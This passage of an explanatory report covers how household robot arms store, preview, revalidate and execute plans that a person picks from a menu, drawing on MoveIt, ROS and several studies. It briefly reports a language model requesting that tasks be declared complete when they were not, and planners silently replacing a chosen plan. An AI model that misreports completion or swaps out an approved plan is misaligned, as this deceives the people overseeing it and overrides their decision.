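The robot should store every plan on the menu, including the rejected ones, along with their order, which previews the person played and a recording of the motion. If a glass breaks, these records can help somebody find out whether the planner proposed a bad path, the preview failed to show the problem or the arm departed from its path. The documentation for ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source framework for robot software, describes a plan structure that holds the planned motions, the planner's model of the scene and the trajectory recorded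 during execution. PickNik, a robotics software company, sells a version of the MoveIt planning software with a debugger that lists every planning attempt in a session, with a cost score for each solution and comments on individual candidates. That session history is useful to an engineer in a laboratory, but a household robot would need a log that survives a restart.

### The branch record

A branch record is the stored data that tie a displayed plan to exactly what the robot will execute. For plan B, it could look like this:

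| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code computed from the rest of the record | Ties the button to one exact plan |
| Observation and time | Camera images and joint positions at 14:02:10 | Shows what the planner had to go on |
| Assumptions | Three glasses, none taller than 14 cm; bottle upright; base stationary | Lists what to check again |
| Trajectory or step list | 800 timed arm postures, then "close gripper" | Is what the robot runs |
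| Seed and versions | Random seed; planner, model and map versions | Helps engineers reproduce the plan |
| Predicted outcome | Bottle in gripper after 8 s; every glass upright | Allows a comparison with the result |
| Checks passed | Arm path clear of known objects; grip not checked | Shows which checks remain |
| Expiry time | 14:02:40 | Limits the plan's age |

Each plan's identifier should be computed from its contents, because a letter or list position can stay the same when the plan changes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single joint angle produces a different code. The button sends this code with the person's choice, and the robot recomputes it from the stored plan before moving. If the codes differ, the robot stays still. A matching code shows only that the plan hasn't changed, so its path could still hit the jug.

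The software has to draw the preview from the stored trajectory. If a separate program makes a smoother or simpler animation, the person will have judged a motion that the robot won't carry out, and comparing hashes of the trajectory won't reveal the difference.

Assumptions are the hardest field to fill in. A planner that works from a table of preconditions, like the one for the bridge-building robot, can supply some of them automatically, but a learned policy has no such table. In both cases, nobody can list an object that the camera missed, which is a good reason to store the original images along with the software's interpretation of them.

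The predicted outcome is most useful when stored as a condition that another program can test. Wake and Wagle's system includes a separate evaluator that determines whether a step has succeeded, regardless of the language model's output. In 120 simulated manipulation runs, the model generated eight requests to declare a task complete, and the evaluator blocked seven because the objects were not in the required state. Wake and Wagle acknowledge that some of the evaluator's tests used the simulator's internal data, which a real robot would not have. A camera can probably confirm that the glasses are still upright, but it may not detect a crack in one.

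### What classical planners already store

MoveIt, an open-source planning package for robots that use ROS, has a component called the Task Constructor that comes close to a branch record. It builds a motion from stages such as approaching an object, grasping it and lifting it. According to MoveIt's guide, developers can run groups of stages in parallel to get alternative solutions, and give each solution a cost based on length, duration or closeness to obstacles. The guide's example uses the RRT-Connect planner.

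The Task Constructor saves each result as a ROS *Solution* message with four fields: the task that generated the plan, the scene at the start, the partial solutions, and the trajectories in order. The starting scene is especially valuable because it records where the glasses were in the software's model when it planned the motion. In MoveIt's Python interface, a solution also has a cost, a comment, its start and end, and a mark if it failed. The message has no top-level field for a random seed or an expiry time. Developers added the planner's identifier to each partial trajectory in October 2025, according to ROS's *Changelog for package moveit_task_constructor_msgs*. A designer could leave the message unchanged and store it in a larger record that adds the missing fields.

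The same saved solution can be used both to preview the motion and to execute it. Code published by ROS shows that the display program can turn the solution it is showing back into a complete message, with the starting scene, later changes to the scene and the trajectories. Goerner's program takes a saved solution as input and runs its trajectories.

MoveIt's pick-and-place tutorial code publishes the first solution in its list for display, then executes the first solution in the list. These are the same plan because planning has already finished. When a person is choosing from a menu, however, the planner might keep searching while they decide. If it found a plan that ranked higher and put it first, the code would execute a plan the person had never seen. Looking the plan up by its identifier prevents this.

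Software can also save the search tree. A tree of 10,000 postures takes up 600 kB if each posture is stored as seven 8-byte joint angles and a 4-byte pointer to the previous posture. If a glass moves, the planner can delete the connections that now hit it and regrow the tree from what is left, which is often quicker than starting over. The repaired path is a new candidate, so it needs a new preview.

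### Saved simulations and world models

A physics simulator can save the position and velocity of every object and the state of its random-number generator, and later continue from that moment. A neural world model can likewise continue from its saved predicted images or internal numbers. If the person asks what would happen after the preview ends, the software can extend the same prediction instead of making another with different random numbers. Storing a hundred uncompressed colour images of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 20 MB.

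The robot doesn't need any of this to carry out a finished trajectory. Learned policies are harder because the record can preserve the movements already computed for the preview, but not those the policy will compute later from new camera images. A preview should therefore mark where the saved movements end. If the robot will run the policy live from the start, the whole preview is a forecast, however much data is stored.

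### What a language model can keep

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. The key-value cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each new token.

Several candidate plans usually begin with the same text: the description of the room, the robot's skills and the person's instruction. The software can process this shared prefix once and give each plan its own continuation. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. It needs

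2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or 128 KiB per token, where the first 2 stands for keys and values. These are assumed figures for a fairly small model. With a shared prefix of 8,000 tokens and four plans of 500 tokens each, the cache takes up

(8,000 + 4 × 500) × 128 KiB = 1,250 MiB

Four separate caches would need 4 × 8,500 × 128 KiB = 4,250 MiB. Sharing the prefix saves about 71% of the memory in this example because the prefix is much longer than the plans.

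A trajectory is tiny by comparison. Ten seconds at 100 postures a second, with a position and a velocity for each of seven joints and 8 bytes per number, come to

10 × 100 × 7 × 2 × 8 = 112,000 bytes

or 112 kB. The unshared part of one plan's cache, at 62.5 MiB, is roughly 585 times as large.

Wake and Wagle measured how much time a shared prefix saves. Their robot follows a behaviour tree, a branching script that specifies which step is active and what to do if it succeeds or fails. At each step, the model reads the instruction and the state of the world once, and the software then scores all the candidates for that step together. The score is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens:

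*s* = (1/*m*) × (log *P*₁ + log *P*₂ + … + log *P*ₘ)

Here *m* is the number of tokens and *P*ⱼ is the probability of the *j*th token, given the text before it. Dividing by *m* reduces the penalty for long options. KnowNo's developers scored letters instead because of that penalty. The scores only rank the candidates, and Wake and Wagle warn against treating them as probabilities that a choice is correct.

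| Task | Without cache reuse | With cache reuse | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (simulated arm) | 207 ms | 99 ms | 2.09× |
| Moving around a kitchen (simulated robot) | 209 ms | 120 ms | 1.75× |
| Setting a timer (computer task) | 170 ms | 132 ms | 1.29× |

The system was 2.36 to 4.15 times faster than a method that writes out its choice one token at a time, but that speedup also reflects other differences between the two programs. The speedup from reusing the cache grew with prefix length, reaching 4.29 times at 283 tokens. With only two candidates, reuse took about twice as long as recomputing, because copying the cache took more time than it saved. Reuse could easily be slower for a menu of two or three short plans, at least with prefixes this short.

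Even the largest saving in the table is about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to someone who spends ten seconds choosing a plan. It matters more to a robot that makes many small decisions between questions. Wake and Wagle's higher task success came from showing the model only the options for the current step, rather than from saving time. The model then chose the right skill and object in 94% of the saved situations, compared with 75% when it saw the options for every step.

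Kirin's experiments test branching more closely, though with a language model that solves logic and mathematics problems rather than a robot. The model passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, so its cache has 192 entries per token. Kirin split the computation partway through, altered the numbers slightly and let each branch continue. The cache holds keys and values but not the numbers passed from one layer to the next, so the software also had to save those numbers at the split. Each branch then computed only the remaining layers. Splitting after layer 24 of the first pass saves 24 of 192 layer computations, or 12.5%, and splitting after the same layer in the fourth pass saves 168, or 87.5%. Kirin reports savings of 13% to 88% while the model reads its input, which matches this arithmetic, but the study didn't measure how long whole runs took.

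An unaltered branch reproduced the original run exactly while the model read its input, and to within rounding error while it wrote its answer. A branch without its own cache drifted from the correct result, so software that mixes up the caches of two plans can corrupt both. The branches added little variety. In one search, 93% of altered branches ended with the same score as the branch they came from. In a small test on four tasks, ordinary random sampling found a correct answer in 75% of cases and branching in 61%. Branching takes little computation, but a person choosing from the results might get several versions of one plan.

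Neither study confirms the memory saving calculated above. Kirin's branches each keep a full copy of the cache, and in Wake and Wagle's tests memory use was about the same with and without reuse. Memory use falls from 4,250 to 1,250 MiB only if the branches share a single copy of the prefix.

A robot's cache also goes out of date quickly. Each token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so a change to one fact invalidates the cache for everything after it. If the position of a glass is at token 1,000 of the 8,000 and the glass moves, the model has to process about 7,000 tokens again, compared with about 100 if the position is at token 7,900. Designers should therefore put lasting facts, such as the furniture and the robot's skills, first and the positions of movable objects last.

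In *KEEP*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compute the cache for each frequently changing fact separately. Facts computed this way can lose their connections, such as the link between a locked door, its key and the table the key is on. On simulated household tasks, a simpler method that reused separate pieces without restoring these connections cut the wait for the first token from 0.41 to 0.21 seconds, but the success rate fell from 44.6% to 34.4%. KEEP recomputes the pieces that matter most to the current request. It ran 2.68 times as fast as planning from plain text, with a loss of accuracy that Yang and colleagues call negligible.

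### The case for planning again

A robot that replays a stored path exactly will miss a bottle that someone has nudged 2 cm to the left. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a system that handles such changes by storing goals. Users specify the states they want, such as "tray at table", a planner fills in the actions, and a tablet shows the resulting plan. When the user presses play, Polaris converts each action in turn into the state it should bring about and sends that state to the robot as a goal. The robot works out its own way to reach the goal and plans again if the world changes.

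Storing only a plan's end state is sensible for small disturbances, because nobody has to predict them. But two plans with the same end state can differ in a way that matters to the person. The end state of "reach over the glasses and take the bottle" is "bottle in gripper". If the direct reach becomes blocked, a planner that has only this goal may move the glasses first. Someone who chose the direct reach to keep the gripper off the glasses would then get the plan they rejected.

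Porfirio and colleagues tested whether seeing the plan helps people write better goals in a study with 32 volunteers. About half could view the plan display while they programmed a robot to help tidy up after a dinner. Their programs left less work for a person to do than the other group's, and the difference was statistically significant. The eight people who used the display to check or correct their work wrote programs that could achieve 3.6 of the four objectives on average, compared with 0.75 for the four who ignored it. However, people who understood the system better may have used the display more. The study doesn't show how closely the robot's behaviour matched the display after replanning. Both groups' robots planned in the same way, and Porfirio and colleagues had deliberately set the robot to stop if a dish was not where the program expected it. Users also saw one plan at a time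 rather than choosing among several.

If the record includes limits as well as a goal, the robot can adapt its path and still stay close to what the person saw in the preview. For plan B, the limits could be "touch no glass" and "stay within 5 mm of the displayed path above the rims". The displayed path clears the rims by 10 mm, so a new path within the limits has at least 5 mm of clearance, provided the glasses haven't moved and the measurements are right. The distance limit can be looser near the bottle, where the gripper has to follow any small movement. If no path meets the limits, the person gets a new preview and chooses again.

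*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for agents that operate computer programs through the screen, with a stricter rule for changes. A revision may change pending steps but must leave completed steps as they were. The system treats the plan as a lasting document whose status is draft, proposal or locked. Before the agent starts, users can generate alternative plans and approve one, which locks it. When the user corrects the agent, the system shows the revised steps beside the old ones and waits for approval. It keeps every approved version in a branching history, with the reason for each change.

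In a test on 26 computer tasks that an agent had failed to complete by itself, corrections improved the result in 23, with about two interventions per task. The first author, an expert, made the corrections, so ordinary users might repair fewer tasks, and a second unaided attempt might also have fixed some of them. Venkatesan and colleagues also turned recorded sessions into written instructions and had the agent carry them out. The final screens were nearly identical to the originals in browser tasks, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1, but only 0.61 to 0.69 in office software, which suggests that the instructions left out details that mattered there.

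Plover's lasting plan also leaves out anything the user does while controlling the mouse. This gap would matter more for a robot. If a person moves a glass by hand halfway through the robot's plan, the record won't include the move unless the robot detects it.

### Old assumptions in saved plans

A plan stored exactly as it was made keeps the planner's mistakes and may be out of date by the time it is used. If the model of the scene made the glasses too short, every replay uses the wrong height. Kim and colleagues found a related problem with outdated plans in simulated agents that work in shared rooms. Their software saves common sequences of plans, such as grasping an object and then putting it in a container, and reuses them without calling a language model. When a language model checked and corrected the saved sequences in the background, delays fell by 65% on average, and the agents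 used half as many tokens. Agents that followed the saved sequences without these checks did much worse, because another agent might already have taken the object.

The background check in Kim and colleagues' system can replace the current plan as soon as the language model's output conflicts with it. This suits an unsupervised simulated agent, but a robot carrying out a person's selection should stop and ask, since silently replacing the plan would undo the selection even if the new plan were better. Just before the arm moves, the robot should use the record's assumptions, observation time and expiry time to check whether the plan is out of date.

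For the robot to run the plan the person saw, the software must keep the plan's identifier, exact trajectory or step list, observation and its time, assumptions, checks passed and expiry time. An investigator also needs the software versions, the predicted outcome and the complete menu, and the seed may help. Search trees, simulator states and key-value caches are convenient but optional, because losing them can slow the software or prevent it from extending a branch but doesn't change a finished plan. If memory runs short, the software should delete the caches first, since the arm trajectories for all three plans at the shelf take up less than 1 MB in total. If a trajectory is missing, the software should remove that plan from the menu instead of generating another under the same name.

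## What should happen between the choice and the movement?

The shelf can change before the arm moves, even if the software stored the plan exactly and registered the right choice. An execution gate is the set of software and hardware checks that a selected plan must pass before the robot can execute it.

### The states of a plan

A designer can build the gate as a series of states. A plan moves to the next state only if a stated condition holds.

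| Next state | Condition for entering it | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The planner returns a complete branch record | The software discards the plan |
| Displayed | The preview comes from the stored trajectory | The plan stays off the menu |
| Selected | An authorised person picks the plan and confirms the pick | The robot stays still until someone answers or the menu expires |
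| Revalidated | The record is unaltered and in date, and its assumptions still fit the scene | The plan becomes refused or expired, and the robot stays still |
| Enabled | A separate safety controller finds the stop devices working and the area clear | The plan becomes refused, and the motors stay locked |
| Executing | Motion starts within half a second of the last check | The plan goes back for revalidation |
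| Finished | The robot has stopped and the predicted outcome holds | The robot holds still and reports the difference |

A plan becomes "expired" when its time runs out, and "refused" when a check fails or something interrupts the motion. It can't return to "selected" from either state. Before the arm can try the same motion again, the software has to observe the scene again and create a new record, and the person has to pick again. This applies even when the obstacle was only a passing hand. Without the rule, a pick from two minutes ago could set the arm moving as soon as the obstacle is gone, when the person no longer expects it.

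### A hand on the shelf

Suppose the camera records the shelf at 14:02:10 and the three plans expire at 14:02:40. At 14:02:22 the person picks "reach over the glasses", and two seconds later they press "go". The gate confirms that the record is unaltered and compares a new camera image with the old one. If the person's hand is on the shelf straightening a glass, it blocks the path. The gate refuses the plan, the arm stays still, and the screen shows the reason, "Hand near the glasses".

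The harder case is a hand that arrives after the arm has started moving. The new image shows a clear shelf, the safety controller releases the motors, and the arm starts to move. Half a second later, the person reaches for a glass. No check before the start could have caught this, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers a metre in half a second. Something therefore has to monitor the area while the arm is moving and be able to stop it.

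Once the hand has gone, the arm is partway along its path and one of the glasses may have moved. The path was safe for the old arrangement, so the software shouldn't resume automatically. It can offer the rest of the path, starting from the arm's current posture, as a new candidate alongside a plan to back out. Backing out needs a collision check too, because the glass may now be behind the gripper.

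Industrial robots often resume automatically once a person has moved far enough away. That is reasonable when someone has walked past a work cell without touching anything, but at the shelf, the person reached in among the objects that the plan depends on.

### Who picked, what they picked and when

The gate should first check that the pick refers to one unaltered branch record, which it can confirm by recomputing the record's identifier. It should also accept each pick only once. A network that gets no acknowledgement may resend the message, and a second "fetch the bottle" could make the arm repeat the motion with the bottle already in its gripper.

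Next, the system should check that the person is allowed to start the robot. In a home, this could mean any adult in the household but not a visiting child, and a remote operator would have to log in. But anyone near the robot should be able to stop it without permission, and a person within its reach should be able to block a plan that a remote operator has picked.

Then comes the expiry time. Suppose people disturb the shelf at random, on average once every ten minutes. The probability that someone has disturbed it within *t* seconds of the observation is

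*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/600)

After 30 seconds this is about 5%, and after five minutes it is about 39%. A designer who accepts 5% would set the expiry time at 30 seconds. The clock has to start when the camera records the scene, even if the person chooses much later, because the plan can become outdated from that moment. If the person needs longer than 30 seconds to decide, the software should observe the scene again in the background. If nothing relevant has changed, it can issue new records for the same motions. Otherwise, the person needs a new menu.

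An expiry time is a crude safeguard, and cameras are usually a better one. But an expiry time still helps with changes that cameras miss, such as someone swapping the wine for a similar bottle.

### Does the plan still fit the scene?

Revalidation compares the selected plan with the current state of the world. A plan that no longer fits is a stale plan.

The easiest check is to compare the arm's current posture with the posture at the start of the plan. MoveIt does this before it runs a trajectory. By default, it does not start the motion if any joint's measured position differs from the trajectory's first point by more than 0.01 (for a rotating joint, 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°). The check also fails if no complete reading of the joints arrives within a second, which is the right default when information is missing.

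If the gripper is 80 cm from the shoulder, an error of 0.01 radians at the shoulder moves it 8 mm, which is most of the 1 cm gap above the glasses. This is tolerable because the arm normally starts well away from the glasses, and the controller then pulls it onto the stored path.

A larger mismatch is more dangerous because nobody has checked the movement that would bring the arm to the start of the path. In a help forum post, *When changing set_max_velocity_scaling_factor(0.5) moveit couldn't plan trajectory*, Dhara (2022) reported that MoveIt refused a trajectory that started with one joint at 0.575 radians, because the joint was at 0.680. That is a difference of 6°, or about 8 cm at the gripper of the same arm. One respondent suggested increasing the tolerance but cautioned that this might not help everything. Such advice is common in software, and following it gradually makes a safety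 check ineffective. Setting MoveIt's tolerance to zero turns the check off, although it sounds like the strictest option. According to the changelog published by ROS, developers added a less drastic remedy in February 2025, a start tolerance for individual joints, so an engineer can now relax the limit for one imprecise joint and leave the others alone.

For a robot on wheels, the gate also has to compare the position of the base. If the base has rolled 3 cm towards the shelf, every joint in the arm can match the stored plan while the gripper is 3 cm out of place.

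The whole path needs a separate check for obstacles. Whether MoveIt can do this depends on which part of the software the designer uses. The monitor in *plan_execution.cpp* (Sucan, 2012) runs 100 times a second while the arm moves. Whenever the software's model of the scene changes, the monitor tests each remaining point of the path for collisions and stops the arm if one is blocked. The motion starts before the monitor's first test, so the monitor is better suited to catching changes during the motion than to rechecking the path beforehand.

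*execute_trajectory_action_capability.cpp* (Wada, 2016) provides the simpler way to run a stored trajectory, and a designer would probably choose it for a menu of saved plans. The code accepts the trajectory, hands it over for execution and waits for the result. The start-state check still applies, but this route does not check the path against the current obstacles, so it would miss a jug that someone put on the shelf while the person was choosing. The designer therefore has to add a collision check before the handover.

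The last part of revalidation checks non-geometric preconditions. The gripper must be empty, the bottle upright and the cabinet door still open. If the software can't confirm one of these preconditions, the gate should treat it as false.

### Why the planner shouldn't check itself

A planner that checks its own plan is likely to repeat its mistake. If a language model has mistaken the vinegar for the wine, asking it whether the plan is correct gives it the same scene description and the same chance to be wrong. A learned model can also confidently answer "yes" to unusual wording, and nobody can test it on every possible input. By contrast, comparing a joint angle with a limit takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can test thoroughly.

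The gate should therefore be a separate program, and the planner should be able to reach the motors only through it. The planner can supply its list of assumptions, but the gate has to test them itself. The gate should also keep working if the planner crashes or floods the computer with requests.

Separate code isn't enough if both programs use the same data. In MoveIt, the planner and Sucan's monitor share one model of the scene. If the depth camera missed a glass, the glass is missing from that model, so the planner can propose a path through it and the monitor will pass that path. A second kind of sensor, such as a force sensor in the wrist, at least fails in different circumstances.

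The gate also has to prevent the robot from replacing the chosen plan without the person's approval. If the scene changes and the path becomes invalid, Sucan's code can stop the arm, plan again and carry on, for up to five planning attempts by default. ROS's *moveit_hybrid_planning* describes a similar demonstration, in which one planner recomputes the path when another detects a collision. Both are useful for a robot that works alone, but a person who has picked one plan could get another. Sucan's replanning is optional, and the code can call a function of the designer's choice just before each execution and then check for a request to cancel. A designer could use that function to show the new plan and cancel the motion unless the person approves it.

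### When nobody answers

*Plan or not* (2014) compares two ways to handle silence in a simulated search-and-rescue task. Nineteen students each worked with a humanoid robot that was counting casualties in an office building. They had 20 minutes to report as many rooms as possible, while the students also solved puzzles that stood in for a rescuer's other duties. A minute into the task, the students learned which doors were blocked, but the robot didn't have this information.

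After every action, the robot displayed a list of possible next actions and beeped. One version also had a planner, which highlighted the action it would take next. If the student did nothing for ten seconds, the version with the planner took the highlighted action, while the other kept waiting.

Teams with the planning robot reported more rooms and did better on the puzzles. The waiting robot guided by a student did no better than the planning robot without one. For most of the session, students let the planning robot act by itself more and more often, then stepped in more as time ran out.

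The experiment doesn't show that robots should act after ten seconds of silence, because the two versions differed in their recommendations as well as their response to silence, and either could explain the results. The planner was also accurate apart from the blocked doors, and pushing a blocked door only wasted time. The students' awareness of what the robot was doing did not differ significantly between the versions, but with 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The published test result, *F*(1, 17) = 3.50, corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.08, not the printed 0.67.

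The study shows that a robot that waits for every answer can waste most of a person's time when they are busy elsewhere. Acting by default is sensible for counting rooms in a simulation. But at the shelf, ten seconds of silence may mean that the person is on the phone, and the robot can wait to move the bottle.

### When the answer comes late

A late answer is harder to handle than no answer, because it shows what the person wanted in a scene that may have since changed. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a delivery robot on pavements. The late answers came from a vision-language model, not a person, but the timing problem is the same.

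The robot's planner generates new candidate paths at least five times a second. The model sees them as numbered lines on the camera image and picks one, which takes one to three seconds. By then the robot has moved and the planner has replaced the paths. Peng and colleagues don't run the old path. They shift it to allow for the robot's movement, compare it with each new candidate, and add the result to the planner's own score:

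*S* = *S*₁ − λ × e^(−*t*/τ) × *D*

Here *S*₁ is the planner's score for the new path, *D* is that path's average distance from the selected path (divided by a fixed scale), and λ sets how much the selection counts. The selection is *t* seconds old, and τ, typically three to five seconds, controls how quickly its influence fades.

For example, path A has a planner score of 0.60 and is 1 m from the selected path, and path B has a planner score of 0.50 and is 0.2 m away. Let λ be 0.2, τ four seconds and the distance scale 1 m. Immediately after the selection, A's adjusted score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and B's is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46, so the robot takes B. After three seconds, the fading factor is 0.47. A's adjusted score is then about 0.51 and B's about 0.48, so the robot takes A.

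On five outdoor routes, with delays of roughly 1.5 to 3 seconds, a human monitor took over whenever the robot was about to do something unsafe:

| Method | Takeovers per 100 m |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 3.49 |
| Follow the selected path until the next answer | 8.15 |
| The same, with a new query every second | 4.40 |
| Add the fading selection to the planner's scores | 1.31 |
| Mix the two as probabilities, which caps the selection's influence | 0.87 |

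Following late selections directly was more than twice as bad as ignoring them. Peng and colleagues' results show that the planner's collision check quickly goes out of date, although they call any choice from the menu "safe by construction" because the planner has already checked every path. The gap between the last two rows may reflect a handful of takeovers, but the second row is clearly worse than the last.

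In a simulation, the robot using the scoring method still reached its destination in over 80% of runs with a five-second delay. The simulated selector always picked the best path available when it received the question, so a real model or person would do worse.

Fading a person's pick works well when the pick is advice but poorly when it is a decision, because nobody tells the person when it stops counting. In the example, the robot switches from B to A after about 1.9 seconds without notice. For an arm moving among glasses, the software could use the same distance measure to find the new plan most like the old pick, then highlight that plan for the person to confirm.

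Changing plans while the robot is moving can also be dangerous. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) describes the problem for learned policies that output one second of movement (50 actions) at a time. A new batch may follow a different strategy from the old one, and switching between them mid-motion can cause sudden, unsafe accelerations. The company's earlier robots avoided this by finishing each batch and stopping before they started the next. Its newer method fixes the actions that will run during the delay and makes the rest of the new batch fit them. This kept the robots working at full speed with total delays of about a third of a second. If a person takes two seconds to answer, the whole batch will already have run, so stopping first is the better model for a human choice.

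### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone that stops its motors falls.

Suppose the robot is holding a heavy tray that has a 1% chance of slipping each second. Its default plan is to put the tray down on a crowded counter, which has a 3% chance of breaking something. The person's answer can reduce that risk by at most three percentage points, and each second of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the answer is likely to come within about three seconds.

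| If nobody answers, the robot... | Works when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in its present position | It can hold that position safely | The scene changes, or a load slips |
| Stops and locks its joints | Little depends on continued motion | It blocks a path or drops a load |
| Carries out a default plan | Every second of delay adds danger | Nobody has judged that plan for this scene |

The risk in the last row is partly avoidable. Each plan on the menu can include its own fallback, such as "if interrupted, put the tray on the left counter", and the preview can show it, so that whoever picks the plan also picks the fallback. The robot still has to check that the left counter is free, but a person has at least considered the idea. The robot should also ask questions early, since where to put the tray becomes urgent once the robot has lifted it.

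### The safety layer

The gate determines whether a plan may start. The safety layer, which usually combines several devices and programs, guards the motion from then on.

Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance between the robot and people for the robot to stop in time. In simplified form, the required distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C*

The person approaches at speed *v*ₕ, and the robot moves towards them at speed *v*ᵣ. The sensors and controller take *T*ᵣ to react, and the robot then needs the time *T*ₛ and the distance *B* to stop. *C* is a margin for measurement errors. Take a hand at 2 m/s, an arm at 0.25 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.2 s, a braking distance of 2.5 cm and a margin of 10 cm. Then

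*S* = 0.6 + 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.75 m

The arm must begin to stop when the person's hand is 75 cm away. Most of that distance comes from the speed of the hand, so slowing the arm helps mainly by shortening the stopping time. In a small kitchen, someone is likely to be within 75 cm of the arm most of the time, so the robot would hardly ever move. Designers can instead limit the arm's force so that a touch doesn't injure anyone, although a gentle push can still knock over a wine glass.

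A control barrier function is a more flexible tool. The designer defines a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may then choose only movements that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant. If *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

For a gripper moving straight towards a fixed glass, let *d* be the distance to the glass, *v* the gripper's speed and *a* its strongest braking. It needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so a suitable choice is

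*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

If *u* is the gripper's acceleration, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the inequality becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

With *v* = 0.5 m/s, *a* = 1 m/s² and γ = 2 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the glass | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 37.5 cm | 0.5 m/s² |
| 20 cm | 7.5 cm | −0.7 m/s² (must brake) |
| 12.5 cm | 0 | −1 m/s² (must brake fully) |

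The software changes the selected plan's acceleration only if it exceeds the limit.

The calculation depends on an accurate distance, *d*. If the camera misses the glass, the arm keeps its speed. The example also assumes that the obstacle stands still. If a hand moves towards the gripper at 1 m/s from 20 cm away, the same inequality requires braking at 2.7 m/s². The arm can brake at only 1 m/s², so no permitted movement is left. For people, the designer has to include their possible speed from the start, which again requires large distances.

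Runtime monitors check for signs that the motion isn't going as planned, such as an unexpected force or a joint that lags behind its path. MoveIt includes a simple one that stops a trajectory if it takes too long. The limit is the planned duration times a scaling factor, plus half a second. With a factor of 1.1, an eight-second plan can run for 9.3 seconds. If the gripper jams against the shelf in the third second, this monitor alone would let it push for at least six more seconds, so the robot needs a force limit too.

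An enabling device is a switch that a person has to hold in a middle position while the robot moves. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because people may do either when they are frightened. Unlike a "go" button, it requires the person's agreement throughout the motion. But a user who needs an assistive arm may not be able to hold a switch for 40 seconds.

An emergency stop overrides everything else and shouldn't depend on the planner or the network. The robot can cut power immediately, or brake first and then cut power. For an arm above a row of glasses, braking first is usually better, provided the joints lock and the gripper keeps hold of the bottle after the power is off.

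A safety layer can change a plan so much that it is no longer the one the person picked. Slowing the arm keeps it on the path shown in the preview, but pushing it sideways around an obstacle may take it over a different glass. A workable rule is that the safety layer may always slow or stop the arm, but any change of path beyond the limits in the branch record ends the plan.

### Plans that take a long time

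The glasses-first plan takes 40 seconds. If it starts 15 seconds after the camera recorded the scene, the last step relies on an observation that is 55 seconds old. At the disturbance rate assumed earlier, the chance that someone has touched the shelf by then is almost 9%.

The robot should therefore commit to the plan in stages. A good place to end a stage is where the robot can wait safely, for example when a glass is standing on the counter and the gripper is empty. At each break, the gate checks the remaining steps against a new observation. If everything still fits, the robot continues without asking a question. Sucan's code has a small version of this check. When one segment of a motion ends, the code checks the next segment for collisions, but it doesn't test whether the previous step achieved its purpose.

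The robot should ask again just before a step that can't be undone, such as pouring wine or cutting bread, even if nothing has changed since the person chose the plan. Someone who approved "make dinner" ten minutes ago may not have thought about which bottle the robot would open. The question should name the step, as in "Open the 2015 bottle?" The robot should save these prompts for irreversible steps so that people keep reading them.

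A changed plan has to go back to the person if the change is material. Designers need to define that in advance, since a planner can describe almost any change as minor. For the shelf, a reasonable list would be:

- The robot will touch an object that it didn't touch in the preview.
- The path leaves the limits that the person approved.
- The plan gains, loses or reorders an irreversible step.
- The plan will take much longer, for example half as long again.

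Learned policies are difficult to fit into this scheme because they can produce a new path several times a second, too often for a person to approve each one. The person can instead approve the region the arm may enter, the objects it may touch, and its maximum speed and force. The gate then checks each short batch of movements against these limits. This gives the person less control than approving an exact trajectory, and the menu should make the difference clear.

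### What standards and EU law require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete application in which it works. The standard calls for emergency and protective stops, and for enabling devices on handheld controls that people use within the robot's reach. Where people and robots share a space, it provides for measures such as speed and separation monitoring or limits on contact force. Choosing a plan on a screen does not replace any of these protections. ISO 13482 applies more closely to a robot that helps someone at home. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so the 2025 edition has no legal application date of its own.

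The EU Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) is binding, and its Annex III allows machinery to start, or restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose. Automatic operation is an exception if it creates no hazard. A "go" button fits the main rule, but a menu that runs a default plan after ten seconds would have to rely on the exception. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space and be able to record data about its safety-related decisions. The Regulation excludes some household appliances, so the maker of a kitchen robot would first have to establish which product law applies.

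The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the Regulation's application date from 14 to 20 January 2027. Manufacturers apply only the older Machinery Directive through 19 January 2027 and only the Regulation from the next day, according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A menu with a "none of these" option and a separate stop device would partly meet these requirements.

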